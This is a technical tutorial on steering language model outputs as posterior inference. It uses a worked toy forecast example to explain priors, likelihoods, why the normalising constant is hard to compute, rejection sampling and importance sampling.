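# Controlling language model outputs as posterior inference: prior, likelihood and importance sampling

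## A language model as a prior, and what a likelihood adds

Controlled generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text that meets a stated requirement, such as a database query that runs or an English sentence with a particular construction. Because a language model is a probability distribution over texts, we can multiply the probability it gives each text by a score for how well the text meets the requirement, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Controlled generation then means sampling from this new distribution, which statisticians call posterior inference. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) puts a variety of generation tasks into this form. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses it to get small models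 to practise set grammar points with learners of English.

### Strings and their probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies often run to more than 100,000 tokens, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, point out. A string is a finite sequence of tokens. Given the string so far, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next, and also a probability for a special end-of-string marker, EOS, which stops the text. The probability of a whole string y = y₁y₂…y_N is the product of these next-token probabilities:

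p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_N | y₁…y_{N−1}) · p(EOS | y₁…y_N)

The bar means "given". Without the last factor, the product would be the probability that a text *begins* with y, which is usually much larger than the probability that the text is exactly y.

For p to be a proper distribution over finite strings, the model must stop with probability 1. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) assumes this and notes that forcing EOS after some maximum length guarantees it.

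This factorisation makes it easy to draw a string from p and to compute p(y) for a given string. We draw a string by sampling a first token, appending it, computing the next set of probabilities, and repeating until we sample EOS. We compute p(y) by multiplying the factors. Quantities that require a sum over many strings are harder to compute.

A toy model that produces four two-word weather forecasts illustrates the arithmetic. The first word is "Rain" with probability 0.8 or "Sun" with probability 0.2. After "Rain", the second word is "today" with probability 0.1 or "tomorrow" with probability 0.9. After "Sun", "today" has probability 0.9 and "tomorrow" has 0.1. The model always stops after the second word, so the EOS factor is 1. "Rain today" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, "Rain tomorrow" 0.72, "Sun today" 0.18 and "Sun tomorrow" 0.02.

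### Bayes' rule for strings

Now suppose that the text should have some attribute t. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, write Bayes' rule for this case as

P(y | t) = p(y) φ(t | y) / Z(t), where Z(t) is the sum of p(y) φ(t | y) over all strings y.

The *prior* p(y) is the language model's distribution before any requirement is imposed. The *likelihood* φ(t | y) is the probability that string y has the required attribute t. The *posterior* P(y | t) is the distribution to sample from, and the *normalising constant* Z(t) makes it sum to 1. When the requirement is fixed, we can drop t and write P(y) = p(y)φ(y)/Z.

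If we require the toy forecast to end in "today", the likelihood is 1 for the two strings that do and 0 for the two that don't, so Z = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. The posterior gives "Rain today" a probability of 0.08/0.26, or 31%, and "Sun today" 0.18/0.26, or 69%. When the likelihood is always 0 or 1, as here, Z is the probability that the model meets the requirement without any conditioning.

The two surviving strings stood in the ratio 4 to 9 before, and they still do. Lipkin and colleagues give this as the reason for preferring conditioning to other ways of imposing a constraint, since no other method preserves the relative probabilities of everything that passes. The posterior departs from the model only as far as the requirement forces it to. (Whether that is a virtue depends on the model. If the prior is badly wrong about which passing strings are sensible, the posterior faithfully keeps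 the mistake.)

The requirement concerned only the last word, but it also changed the distribution of the first: "Rain" opened 80% of forecasts before and now opens 31%. A sampler working from left to right therefore has to consider, when choosing the first word, how likely each option is to lead to an allowed second word. If it only forbade "tomorrow" at the second word, "Rain" would still open 80% of forecasts, and the samples would not follow the posterior. Z is easy to compute with four strings, but for a real model it is a sum over all possible strings and is generally intractable.

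### Constraints, classifiers and potentials

The likelihood can come from very different sources. A *hard constraint* is a likelihood that takes only the values 0 and 1. For example, one grammar point in McCurdy and colleagues' work is the verb "enjoy" followed by an -ing form. Their program parses the sentence and checks for this construction, so "I enjoy cycling" gets a 1 and "I enjoy something" gets a 0.

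A *classifier's probability* can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Xefteri and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier, where φ(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label "positive" for string y. In their own application, the user specifies a syntax tree with the words left blank, and φ(y) is the probability, according to a trained syntactic model, that y has that tree. For one such tree, "There is always a chance" and "There is never a reason" both get φ = 0.99, so they differ only in their prior probability, which is about 3.4 times as high for the first. When GPT-4 was prompted with the same tree, it produced "There is clearly a big problem", which gets φ = 0 because the extra adjective makes the tree impossible.

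In the toy example, suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to forecasts that end in "today" and 0.1 to those that end in "tomorrow". Then Z = 0.072 + 0.072 + 0.162 + 0.002 = 0.308.

| String | Prior | Hard φ | Posterior | Soft φ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain today | 0.08 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.234 |
| Rain tomorrow | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.234 |
| Sun today | 0.18 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.526 |
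| Sun tomorrow | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

"Rain tomorrow" is still possible under the posterior, and is as probable as "Rain today". The language model gives it nine times the probability of "Rain today", but the classifier gives it one ninth of the likelihood, so the two factors cancel.

A general *potential* can be any non-negative score, not just a probability. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) list scores from running partial code on a test case, from simulating a robot's environment and from another language model's critique, and they multiply several potentials together when a task has several requirements. The only technical concern is that the infinite sum for Z might not converge, but it does whenever the potential has an upper bound.

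A potential can also be built from a reward, which is a number, possibly negative, assigned to each string. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β sets how much it counts. If the toy forecasts have a reward of 1 for "today" and 0 for "tomorrow", and β is about 0.455, the potential is 9 for "today" and 1 for "tomorrow". This is the same ratio as the classifier's, so the posterior is the same, but Z is now 3.08, which is not a probability. As β shrinks towards zero, the posterior approaches the hard-constraint answer, and as β grows, it returns to the prior.

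Korbak and colleagues argue that a model trained only to maximize reward collapses onto one string or a handful of them, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Sampling from the posterior, rather than looking for the string with the highest reward, keeps the spread of the original model. Korbak and colleagues also separate defining the target distribution from sampling from it, because either can fail on its own. If a sentiment classifier mistakes sarcasm for praise, for example, the target is wrong, and better sampling will not fix it.

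The acceptance threshold can be adjustable. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) builds a potential from a rough estimate of how risky each string is, with one parameter setting how much risk to tolerate. Z is then the total probability the model assigns to strings that meet the threshold.

### Why a prompt is a different prior

The obvious alternative is to ask. Put "End your forecast with the word today" in front, and let the model continue.

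This conditions the model on the text beginning with that instruction, but not on the continuation obeying it. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "today" to 0.95 after either first word and leaves that of "Rain" at 0.8. The model now complies 95% of the time, but 80% of its compliant forecasts are for rain, compared with 31% under the posterior. The prompt has replaced one prior with another. Xefteri and colleagues treat instructions this way, as a change to p(y) like filtering out improbable tokens, with the likelihood still to be applied afterwards.

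Prompted models often fail to meet format requirements. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three format requirements that a program could check in the final response. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. None of the tasks was impossible, since a strong model had passed each one at least once in up to eight tries. Stronger models will presumably score higher. Simple bans can fail too. *Constrained Decoding is Posterior Inference* (Geng, 2024) gives the example of telling a model never to use the word "the", an instruction it stops following after several rounds of dialogue.

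In Bayesian terms, a better prompt helps by giving a prior with a larger Z. In results that McCurdy and colleagues cite, Llama 3.1 8B produced the target grammar 39% of the time with a basic prompt and 78% of the time with a detailed one.

Prompting cannot reproduce every posterior, even in principle. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with the coin's bias drawn afresh for each sequence. A prompt for such a network is a run of flips, and each flip is evidence about the bias. A long enough prompt can make the network predict as if the coin lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt can make it predict an even mixture of 20% coins and 80% coins, because more evidence narrows the prediction towards one coin. Prompts made of optimised vectors instead of tokens also failed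 on the mixture, whereas changing the network's weights could succeed. The networks were tiny and coin flips differ from language, but the obstacle comes from how conditioning on a prefix works, not from the networks' size.

Even when a good prompt exists, it may look nothing like the target. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) considers a predictor whose training data came half from coins that land heads 20% of the time and half from coins that land heads 70% of the time. The best prompt for getting 70% heads is all heads, because that rules out the other coin fastest. This is hard to guess without knowing the training distribution, which is rarely public for commercial models.

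In two studies, writing the desired probabilities into the prompt and asking for a sample did not reliably produce samples with those probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to pick uniformly from a short list favour some items, and that this bias persists in larger or more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares ten prompts by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The eight prompts that requested one sample per call produced distributions between 0.43 and 0.52 from the target. The two that asked the model to write out the distribution, as a list of examples or as explicit probabilities, came within 0.03. A model can therefore describe a distribution accurately even when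 repeated calls do not sample from it correctly.

### Rejection sampling

A simple way to draw from the posterior is to sample complete strings from p until one meets the requirement, and keep only that one.

For a hard constraint this is exact. A single draw produces string y and passes it with probability p(y)φ(y). The probability that a draw passes at all is the sum of these, which is Z. So among kept strings, y turns up with probability p(y)φ(y)/Z, the posterior by definition. Nobody has to compute Z along the way, and the very first kept string already has the right distribution. (A soft likelihood between 0 and 1 needs only a small change: keep y with probability φ(y).)

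This method is slow when Z is small. Each draw passes with probability Z, so a kept string takes 1/Z draws on average. In the toy forecast, Z is 0.26, so the average is about 4 draws, and there is a 5% chance that ten draws in a row fail. If Z is one in a million, the average is a million draws, and there is a 37% chance that the first million all fail. At one draw per second, the average wait is eleven and a half days.

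Real tasks span this range. Parys and colleagues ran rejection sampling with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require a SQL query, and needed 2.06 draws per query. They needed 793 draws to get 100 valid molecules, about eight each, though this somewhat overstates 1/Z because they discarded duplicates. When generating XML files to test a parser, they did not get 100 valid files in 2,000 draws. They note that fewer than 1% of draws pass in many structured domains.

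Their own algorithm reduces the waste and stays exact by never drawing the same invalid string twice. If the first draw in the toy example is "Rain tomorrow", the algorithm removes that string and its 0.72 probability, then makes the next draw from the remaining 0.28 of the prior, rescaled. Now 0.26/0.28, or 93%, of draws pass, and "Rain today" and "Sun today" are still in the ratio 4 to 9. On real models, the algorithm also removes every other next token that would have broken the constraint at any point along the string just drawn. This requires a fast test of whether an unfinished string can still be completed validly. The algorithm cut the draws for molecules from 793 to 183, and the draws per SQL query from 2.06 to 1.11.

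Pruning works when failed strings share a beginning, because ruling out that beginning removes a lot of probability. It works poorly for a requirement on the twentieth token, because the first nineteen can vary freely and each failure rules out only a little probability. Pruning is also not enough when the model gives almost no probability to valid strings, and Parys and colleagues accept that approximate methods may then be more practical.

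## Why the normalising constant cannot be computed: from speech recognition to hardness proofs

Speech recognition engineers were already using a language model as a prior in the 1970s. In their *noisy-channel model*, a speaker has a sentence y in mind, and the voice, the room and the microphone turn it into a recording a. The recogniser has to work back from a to y. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | a) = p(y) φ(a | y) / Z(a)

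The likelihood φ(a | y) comes from an *acoustic model*, which estimates how probable the recording would be if the speaker had said y. "They sold their house" and "They sold there house" sound the same, so the acoustic model gives them the same likelihood, and any difference in their posterior probabilities comes from the prior. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) defines a statistical language model as a probability distribution over all possible sentences, so such a model can serve as the prior in this formula.

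A dictation program prints only the most probable sentence. Z(a) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and rank candidates by p(y)φ(a | y). Suppose someone reads out one of the four toy forecasts over a bad line, and the acoustic model gives 0.9 to sentences ending in "today" and 0.1 to the others. (Real acoustic likelihoods are minute, but only their ratios matter.) These scores match the soft classifier's, so "Sun today" wins with a product of 0.162 and is 2.25 times as probable as either forecast for rain. Neither result requires computing the sum Z(a). Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, make the same point about comparing any two strings.

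We need Z when we want probabilities as well as a ranking. The recogniser's confidence in "Sun today" should be 0.162/0.308, or 53%, where the denominator is Z, the sum over all the strings.

### Whole-sentence models

The recognisers of that period mostly used *n-gram* models, which predict each word from the few words before it. A trigram model, for example, looks at the previous two. As Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, point out, predicting word by word is a poor way to express properties of the sentence as a whole. They proposed to model the whole sentence directly. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu set out the approach at length in *Whole-sentence exponential language models* (2001), with this formula:

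P(y) = p₀(y) · exp(λ₁f₁(y) + … + λ_k f_k(y)) / Z

Here p₀ is an existing language model, such as a trigram model. Each feature f_i measures a property of the sentence, and its weight λ_i makes sentences with that property more or less probable. The formula multiplies the prior p₀ by a potential, which has the same form as the one Korbak and colleagues later built from a reward.

The features can be anything a program can compute. Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, ran a simple parser over real text and over artificial text generated by a trigram model, and compared how often each grammatical feature occurred in each. If a feature is common in real sentences and rare in artificial ones, the trigram model produces it too rarely, and a positive λ can correct this.

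Training is where Z gets in the way. Take the toy prior as p₀, with a single feature that is 1 for forecasts ending in "today" and 0 otherwise. Then Z = 0.26e^λ + 0.74. Suppose that 76% of the forecasts in the training data end in "today". With λ = 0 the model's own rate is 26%, which is too low, so training raises λ. It stops at λ ≈ 2.2, where e^λ = 9, Z = 3.08 and the model's rate is 2.34/3.08, or 76%. (This is the same posterior that the soft classifier gave.)

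At every step, the training algorithm must compute how often each feature occurs under the current model. This is because the log-probability of a training sentence contains the term −log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to λ_i is the average of f_i over everything the model can produce. That average is easy to compute over four strings, but for English it runs over every possible sentence and changes whenever the weights do.

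A word-by-word model requires a much smaller sum. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, used pairs of words in which seeing the first makes the second more likely later in the document. Such a model normalises over the vocabulary at each position, which Chen and Rosenfeld considered too slow in many cases. Whole-sentence models can't be normalised exactly, so Chen and Rosenfeld used sampling to train them. Tan and colleagues (2012), in *A Scalable Distributed Syntactic, Semantic, and Lexical Language Model*, say that the sampling methods for models this complex require a great deal of computation.

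### What an exact sampler needs to know

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ strings of length n, which is 10¹⁰⁰ strings for V = 100,000 and n = 20. A computer that scored a trillion strings per second would need 10⁸⁸ seconds to score them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

A sum isn't hard to compute just because it has many terms. The sum of the prior probabilities of all strings also has astronomically many terms, but we know that it equals 1.

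Suppose we want to sample from the posterior one token at a time, as we do from the prior. For an unfinished string x, define the *expected future likelihood* ψ*(x) as the average of φ over the model's own completions:

ψ*(x) = the sum, over all completions z, of p(z | x) φ(xz)

For the toy model and the requirement to end in "today", ψ*("Rain") = 0.1 and ψ*("Sun") = 0.9. The posterior probability that the next token is t is then

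P(t | x) = p(t | x) · ψ*(xt) / ψ*(x)

That is, we multiply the model's next-token probability by the average of φ over the model's continuations after t, then rescale. When x is empty, ψ*(x) is the average of φ over everything the model can produce, which is Z. In the toy example, Z is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Under this rule, the first token is therefore "Rain" with probability 0.8 × 0.1/0.26, or 31%, which is the correct probability. If the first token is "Sun", the next is "today" with probability 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1.

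Exact token-by-token control therefore requires a quantity like Z at every prefix. Any method that computes the exact posterior next-token probabilities also gives us Z, because we could multiply them along any allowed string y to get P(y), and then Z = p(y)φ(y)/P(y). For "Sun today" that is 0.18/0.692 = 0.26. Rejection sampling avoids computing Z because it never computes a posterior probability, but it needs an average of 1/Z draws per accepted string.

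### Why n-gram models escape and transformers don't

For an n-gram model we can compute ψ* exactly. A bigram model, for example, looks only at the previous word. If the string must have exactly 20 words, two prefixes of the same length that end in the same word have the same distribution over continuations, so they share one value of ψ*. We can store these values in a table with one entry for each position and last word. Each entry is a weighted average of entries one position later, so we fill in the table backwards from position 20. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the sum over strings has 10¹⁰⁰ terms, but the table has only 2 million entries. Filling it takes about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a laptop can do in minutes.

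This method is called dynamic programming. It also handles any requirement that a program with a fixed amount of memory can check while reading from left to right (a *regular* constraint). For "the string contains the word umbrella", we keep separate entries for prefixes that contain the word and prefixes that don't, which doubles the table. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes the general version, which combines the states of the model with those of the constraint checker.

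A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes its next-token probabilities from the entire prefix. A name in the first sentence of a letter can determine a word in the last one. Two prefixes that end in the same ten words can lead to different probabilities for the text that follows, so in general we can't merge their entries. The table needs a row for every prefix, and its size again grows as Vⁿ.

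But this rules out only one algorithm. We need complexity theory to see why an undiscovered faster one is unlikely to exist.

### Easy to score, hard to continue

The proofs rely on *satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula, such as "(a or b) and (b or c)", can be made true by some assignment of true or false to its variables. Checking a given assignment is quick, so SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.

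Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider strings that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. We can get a distribution over such strings by conditioning a prior that picks 0, 1 or EOS with equal probability at every step. The likelihood is 1 if a string has this form and 0 otherwise. Scoring a string takes only one check of the formula. All satisfying assignments of a given formula have the same length and so the same probability.

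Suppose we had the exact next-token probabilities of this posterior. To find out whether a formula F has a solution, we add a new variable t in front and write a larger formula G. G is true when t and all the other variables are false, or when t is true and F holds, so it always has at least one solution. If F has s solutions, then G has s + 1, and t is true in s of them. After the prefix that spells out G, the next bit is therefore 1 with probability s/(s + 1). This is zero if F has no solution and at least a half if it has one, so computing this single next-token probability, even roughly, would solve SAT.

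Training a network to produce these probabilities doesn't help either. Lin and colleagues allow the parameters to come from any amount of data and computation, and require only that their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the string. Under the widely held assumption that no set of parameters of that size can make NP-complete problems easy, some distributions of this kind have a support (the set of strings with positive probability) that no such autoregressive model can match. Lin and colleagues also prove that approximating the non-zero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor can be hard.

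They present this as a trade-off. An *energy-based model* gives each string a non-negative weight without normalising the weights. The unnormalised posterior p(y)φ(y) is an example. Such models can represent more distributions than autoregressive ones, but they do not allow efficient sampling or normalisation. A lookup table could keep both, but its size would grow exponentially with string length.

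### When Z is uncomputable

No algorithm can compute Z for every energy-based model. Lin and McCarthy start from the same prior, where a string of n bits has probability (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ and the total is 1. They then choose a computer program and add k to the weight of one string, the complete step-by-step record of that program running until it stops. Each string is still easy to score, because we can check a record line by line. Z is now 1 + k if the program ever stops and 1 if it runs forever. An algorithm that computed Z for every such model would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s.

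No algorithm that finishes in finite time, even a randomised one, can reliably estimate Z to within any fixed factor for all of these models. Lin and McCarthy construct a single model for which Z is either 1 or 2, but which of the two cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, provided that those axioms are consistent. They also show that idealised transformers with unlimited numerical precision can compute weights like these.

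Conditioning a language model on a hard constraint can't lead to this. The bonus multiplies the prior weight of the record by 1 + k · 3ⁿ⁺¹, which has no upper bound because n can be arbitrarily large. A constraint or a classifier's probability never exceeds 1, so multiplying by it can never increase a string's prior weight. Lin and McCarthy prove that Z is then computable. We list strings, adding up both their prior probability and their contribution to Z, and stop when the remaining strings have very little prior probability.

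In the toy example with the hard constraint, suppose we have listed "Rain tomorrow" and "Sun today". Together they have prior probability 0.90, and they contribute 0 and 0.18 to Z. The remaining strings can add at most 0.10, so Z is between 0.18 and 0.28; its exact value is 0.26. We can compute such bounds for any potential with a known upper bound by first dividing the potential by that bound.

This guarantee holds only in principle. If no single string has a prior probability above 10⁻²⁰, covering 99% of the prior takes at least about 10²⁰ strings.

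### Why even a fixed length is hard

In the SAT example above, the prior was trivial and the constraint was complicated. Pachet and Roy showed in April 2026 that the normalising constant can be just as hard to compute with a trivial constraint, namely that the string has a given length.

The proof builds a language model from any formula F with m variables. The model first produces m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so every assignment of the variables has probability 1/2ᵐ. If the bits satisfy F, it produces EOS immediately, and otherwise it produces one more token and then EOS. Every next-token probability is quick to compute because the only substantial step is checking F once.

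Now condition on the output having length m + 1, counting EOS as a token. The outputs of that length are exactly the assignments that satisfy F, so

Z = (number of satisfying assignments of F) / 2ᵐ

The formula "(a or b) and (b or c)" is true whenever b is true, which accounts for four of the eight assignments. If b is false, a and c must both be true, which gives one more. So Z = 5/8, and anyone who can compute Z can count the solutions by multiplying it by 8.

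Counting the solutions of a formula is harder than deciding whether there is one. It is complete for #P ("sharp P"), the class of counting versions of NP problems. Computing Z exactly for models of this kind is therefore *#P-hard*. A fast general method for computing Z would also count solutions fast, which would make P equal to NP.

A fixed-length constraint is regular and can be checked with a counter, so the normalising constant would be easy to compute for a bigram model, and the difficulty comes entirely from the prior. Several more natural constraints include this one as a special case. One is a line of verse with a fixed number of syllables, which reduces to fixed length if every token has one syllable. Another is filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending. The beginning is no problem, but the ending is a condition on future tokens, so the sampler needs ψ* to account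 for it.

Pachet and Roy also prove that finding the most probable string is NP-hard. Their model has two versions of the extra token, each with probability 1/2. An assignment that does not satisfy F is split between two strings with probability 1/2ᵐ⁺¹ each, while one that satisfies F remains a single string with probability 1/2ᵐ. So if F has a solution, the most probable string contains one. The old speech recognisers could ignore Z, but they still had to search for the best sentence, and the limited memory of n-gram models made that search easier.

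### What the proofs leave open

These worst-case results show that no fast exact method works for *every* model and constraint, unless some very surprising things are true. They don't show how hard it is to get twelve syllables out of a particular model. The models in the proofs are built to evaluate formulas, and the problem could be much easier for a model trained on ordinary text and an ordinary requirement. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) raises a similar objection to arguments about the limits of language models, that worst-case results don't account for average-case complexity.

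Some requirements are easy to enforce with any model. If the text has to start with a given prefix, we supply the prefix and let the model continue. More generally, Pachet and Roy note that a constraint that depends only on a bounded number of opening tokens can be enforced as the model generates those tokens.

Until October 2026, one could also have argued that exact conditioning must take *exponential* time. Such arguments usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes time 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic have both refuted the hypothesis, with algorithms that also count solutions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains this for OpenAI's algorithm, and Anthropic's appears in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have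 lost their support, though they may still be true.

Z is still #P-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis, and the new running times still grow faster than any polynomial. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) still lists P versus NP as open. Nothing changes in practice either. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

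In November 2026 Anthropic proved that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, can't be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Computing the permanent is #P-complete, but the proof doesn't show that counting is hard for ordinary programs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that methods that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computation, and that we still don't know whether #P problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

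Pachet and Roy's theorem is about computing Z exactly, but an estimate may be enough. For the formula with five solutions out of eight, we could run the model 1,000 times and calculate the fraction of outputs that have the right length. This fraction would be within about 0.03 of 5/8 in 95% of experiments. The method works for formulas with any number of variables, as long as an error of 0.03 is acceptable.

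The sampling error is not acceptable when Z is small. If only one of 2¹⁰⁰ assignments satisfies the formula, a million runs will almost certainly all fail, and the estimate of Z will be zero. Estimating Z to within a factor of two, or even a thousand, would require distinguishing one solution from none, which is again SAT.

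## Importance sampling: the estimator, its guarantees and its cost

When Z is small, the language model rarely produces a string that meets the requirement. In *importance sampling*, we instead draw from another distribution Q, the *proposal*, that produces such strings more often. The draws then come in the wrong proportions, so we weight them. If Q produces a string ten times as often as the language model does, we count each occurrence as a tenth.

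Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall described importance sampling in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (1953) as one of three general ideas for reaching the same accuracy with fewer random draws. It suits Bayesian statistics because it needs only the product of prior and likelihood, not the normalising constant. In *Bayesian Inference in Econometric Models Using Monte Carlo Integration* (1989), Geweke built proposals from bell-shaped approximations to the posterior. The paper also gave conditions under which the estimates converge to the true values and we can assess their accuracy reliably.

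### Drawing and weighing strings

For language models, the algorithm that Xefteri and colleagues give works as follows:

1. Draw M strings independently from Q.
2. Give each string the *importance weight* w(y) = p(y)φ(y)/Q(y). A drawn string together with its weight is a *particle*.
3. Average the M weights. The result, Ẑ, is an estimate of Z.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. These shares, added up over identical strings, form an approximation P̂ to the posterior.
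5. To output a single string, pick one of the M particles at random, with its share as its probability.

Q is usually another language model, or the same one with altered next-token probabilities. We must be able to sample from Q and compute Q(y), and Q must assign positive probability to every string that has positive posterior probability.

If the toy forecasts must end in "today", one possible proposal chooses the first word as the language model does and then always writes "today". This is the sampler from the first section that only forbids "tomorrow" at the second word. This proposal produces "Rain today" with probability 0.8 and "Sun today" with probability 0.2. The weights are 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 for rain and 0.18/0.2 = 0.9 for sun.

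Suppose five draws give four forecasts of rain and one of sun. The weights add up to 4 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.3, so Ẑ = 1.3/5 = 0.26, and "Sun today" has 0.9/1.3, or 69%, of the total weight. Both estimates are exactly right, but only because one draw in five was for sun, which matches the proposal's rate. A sample of five with a different number of sun forecasts would give different estimates.

A program can compute the weight while it writes the string. The weight starts at 1. Each time the program adds a token t to the unfinished string x, it multiplies the weight by p(t | x)/Q(t | x). It does the same for EOS, then multiplies by φ(y). For "Sun today", the factors are 0.2/0.2 = 1 for the first word, 0.9/1 = 0.9 for the second, and 1 for both EOS and φ(y). Later methods use this running weight to abandon unpromising strings early. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying because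 the probabilities soon become tiny. In an example from Xefteri and colleagues, the five-word sentence "There is always a chance" has a prior probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

### The estimate of Z is unbiased

The expected weight of a string drawn from Q is

E[w(y)] = the sum, over all strings y, of Q(y) · p(y)φ(y)/Q(y)

= the sum, over all strings y, of p(y)φ(y) = Z

Each of the M weights has expectation Z, so their average does too. This holds for any M and for any proposal that can produce every string with nonzero posterior probability. In the toy example, the expected weight is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

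An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. A single draw here gives an estimate of either 0.1 or 0.9, while the true value is 0.26. The standard deviation of one weight is 0.32. Averaging M weights reduces it to 0.32/√M, which is 0.10 for ten draws and 0.01 for a thousand.

A better proposal makes the weights more equal. If Q were the posterior itself, every string would have the weight p(y)φ(y) / (p(y)φ(y)/Z) = Z, and one draw would give the exact answer. We normally can't draw from the posterior, so we aim for a proposal close to it. Satisfying the requirement isn't enough, since the toy proposal does so every time and one of its weights is still nine times the other.

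The language model can also serve as its own proposal. Then p(y) and Q(y) cancel, and the weight is φ(y). Amaya and Benedí (2000), in *Using Perfect Sampling in Parameter Estimation of a Whole Sentence Maximum Entropy*, credit Chen and Rosenfeld with estimating Z for whole-sentence models this way, by drawing sentences from the existing model p₀ and averaging their potentials. For the toy whole-sentence model, this average approaches Z = 3.08.

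Importance sampling also appealed to people training such models because they could reuse one set of draws for many targets. Changing the feature weights λ changes φ, but the sentences and their features stay the same. In *Fitting maximum entropy models on large sample spaces*, Schofield timed the steps for a model with 521,559 features. Drawing 100,000 sentences from a trigram model took 1,145 seconds, and computing their features took 406 seconds. After that, each new estimate of the feature averages took about 9 seconds.

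### Why the approximate posterior is biased

With M = 1, the only particle has a share of 100% whatever its weight, so we output a plain draw from Q. In the toy example, we then output "Sun today" with probability 0.20, although its posterior probability is 0.69. With M = 2, both draws are for sun 4% of the time, and we output "Sun today". Exactly one is for sun 32% of the time, and we output it with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If neither is for sun, we can't output it. The total probability is therefore 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.33. It rises to 0.61 with M = 10, and with M = 100 it is within 0.01 of the posterior probability.

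The cause is the division in step 4. The numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio is not. In ten draws we expect two for sun, which gives "Sun today" its correct share of 1.8/2.6, or 69%. One more sunny draw raises the share by 10 percentage points, to 79%, but one fewer lowers it by 19, to 50%. Samples with too few sunny draws therefore pull the average down more than samples with too many pull it up.

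The bias disappears as M grows. By the law of large numbers, the average weight approaches Z. The total weight of the draws equal to a particular string y, divided by M, approaches p(y)φ(y). The ratio of the two therefore approaches p(y)φ(y)/Z, which is P(y), making the estimate *consistent*. Rejection sampling has no such error, but the number of draws it needs is random and has no upper limit. Importance sampling gives an approximate result using a number of draws fixed in advance.

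### Effective sample size

A thousand particles are worth little if one of them has nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is M if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the five toy draws it is 1.3²/(4 × 0.01 + 0.81) = 1.99, so they are worth about two draws from the posterior. In the long run, each draw from the proposal that always writes "today" adds 0.26²/0.17 = 0.40 to the effective sample size, where 0.17 is the average squared weight. With the language model as the proposal, the weights are 0 or 1, and each draw adds 0.26²/0.26 = 0.26. The first proposal is therefore about one and a half times as efficient per draw.

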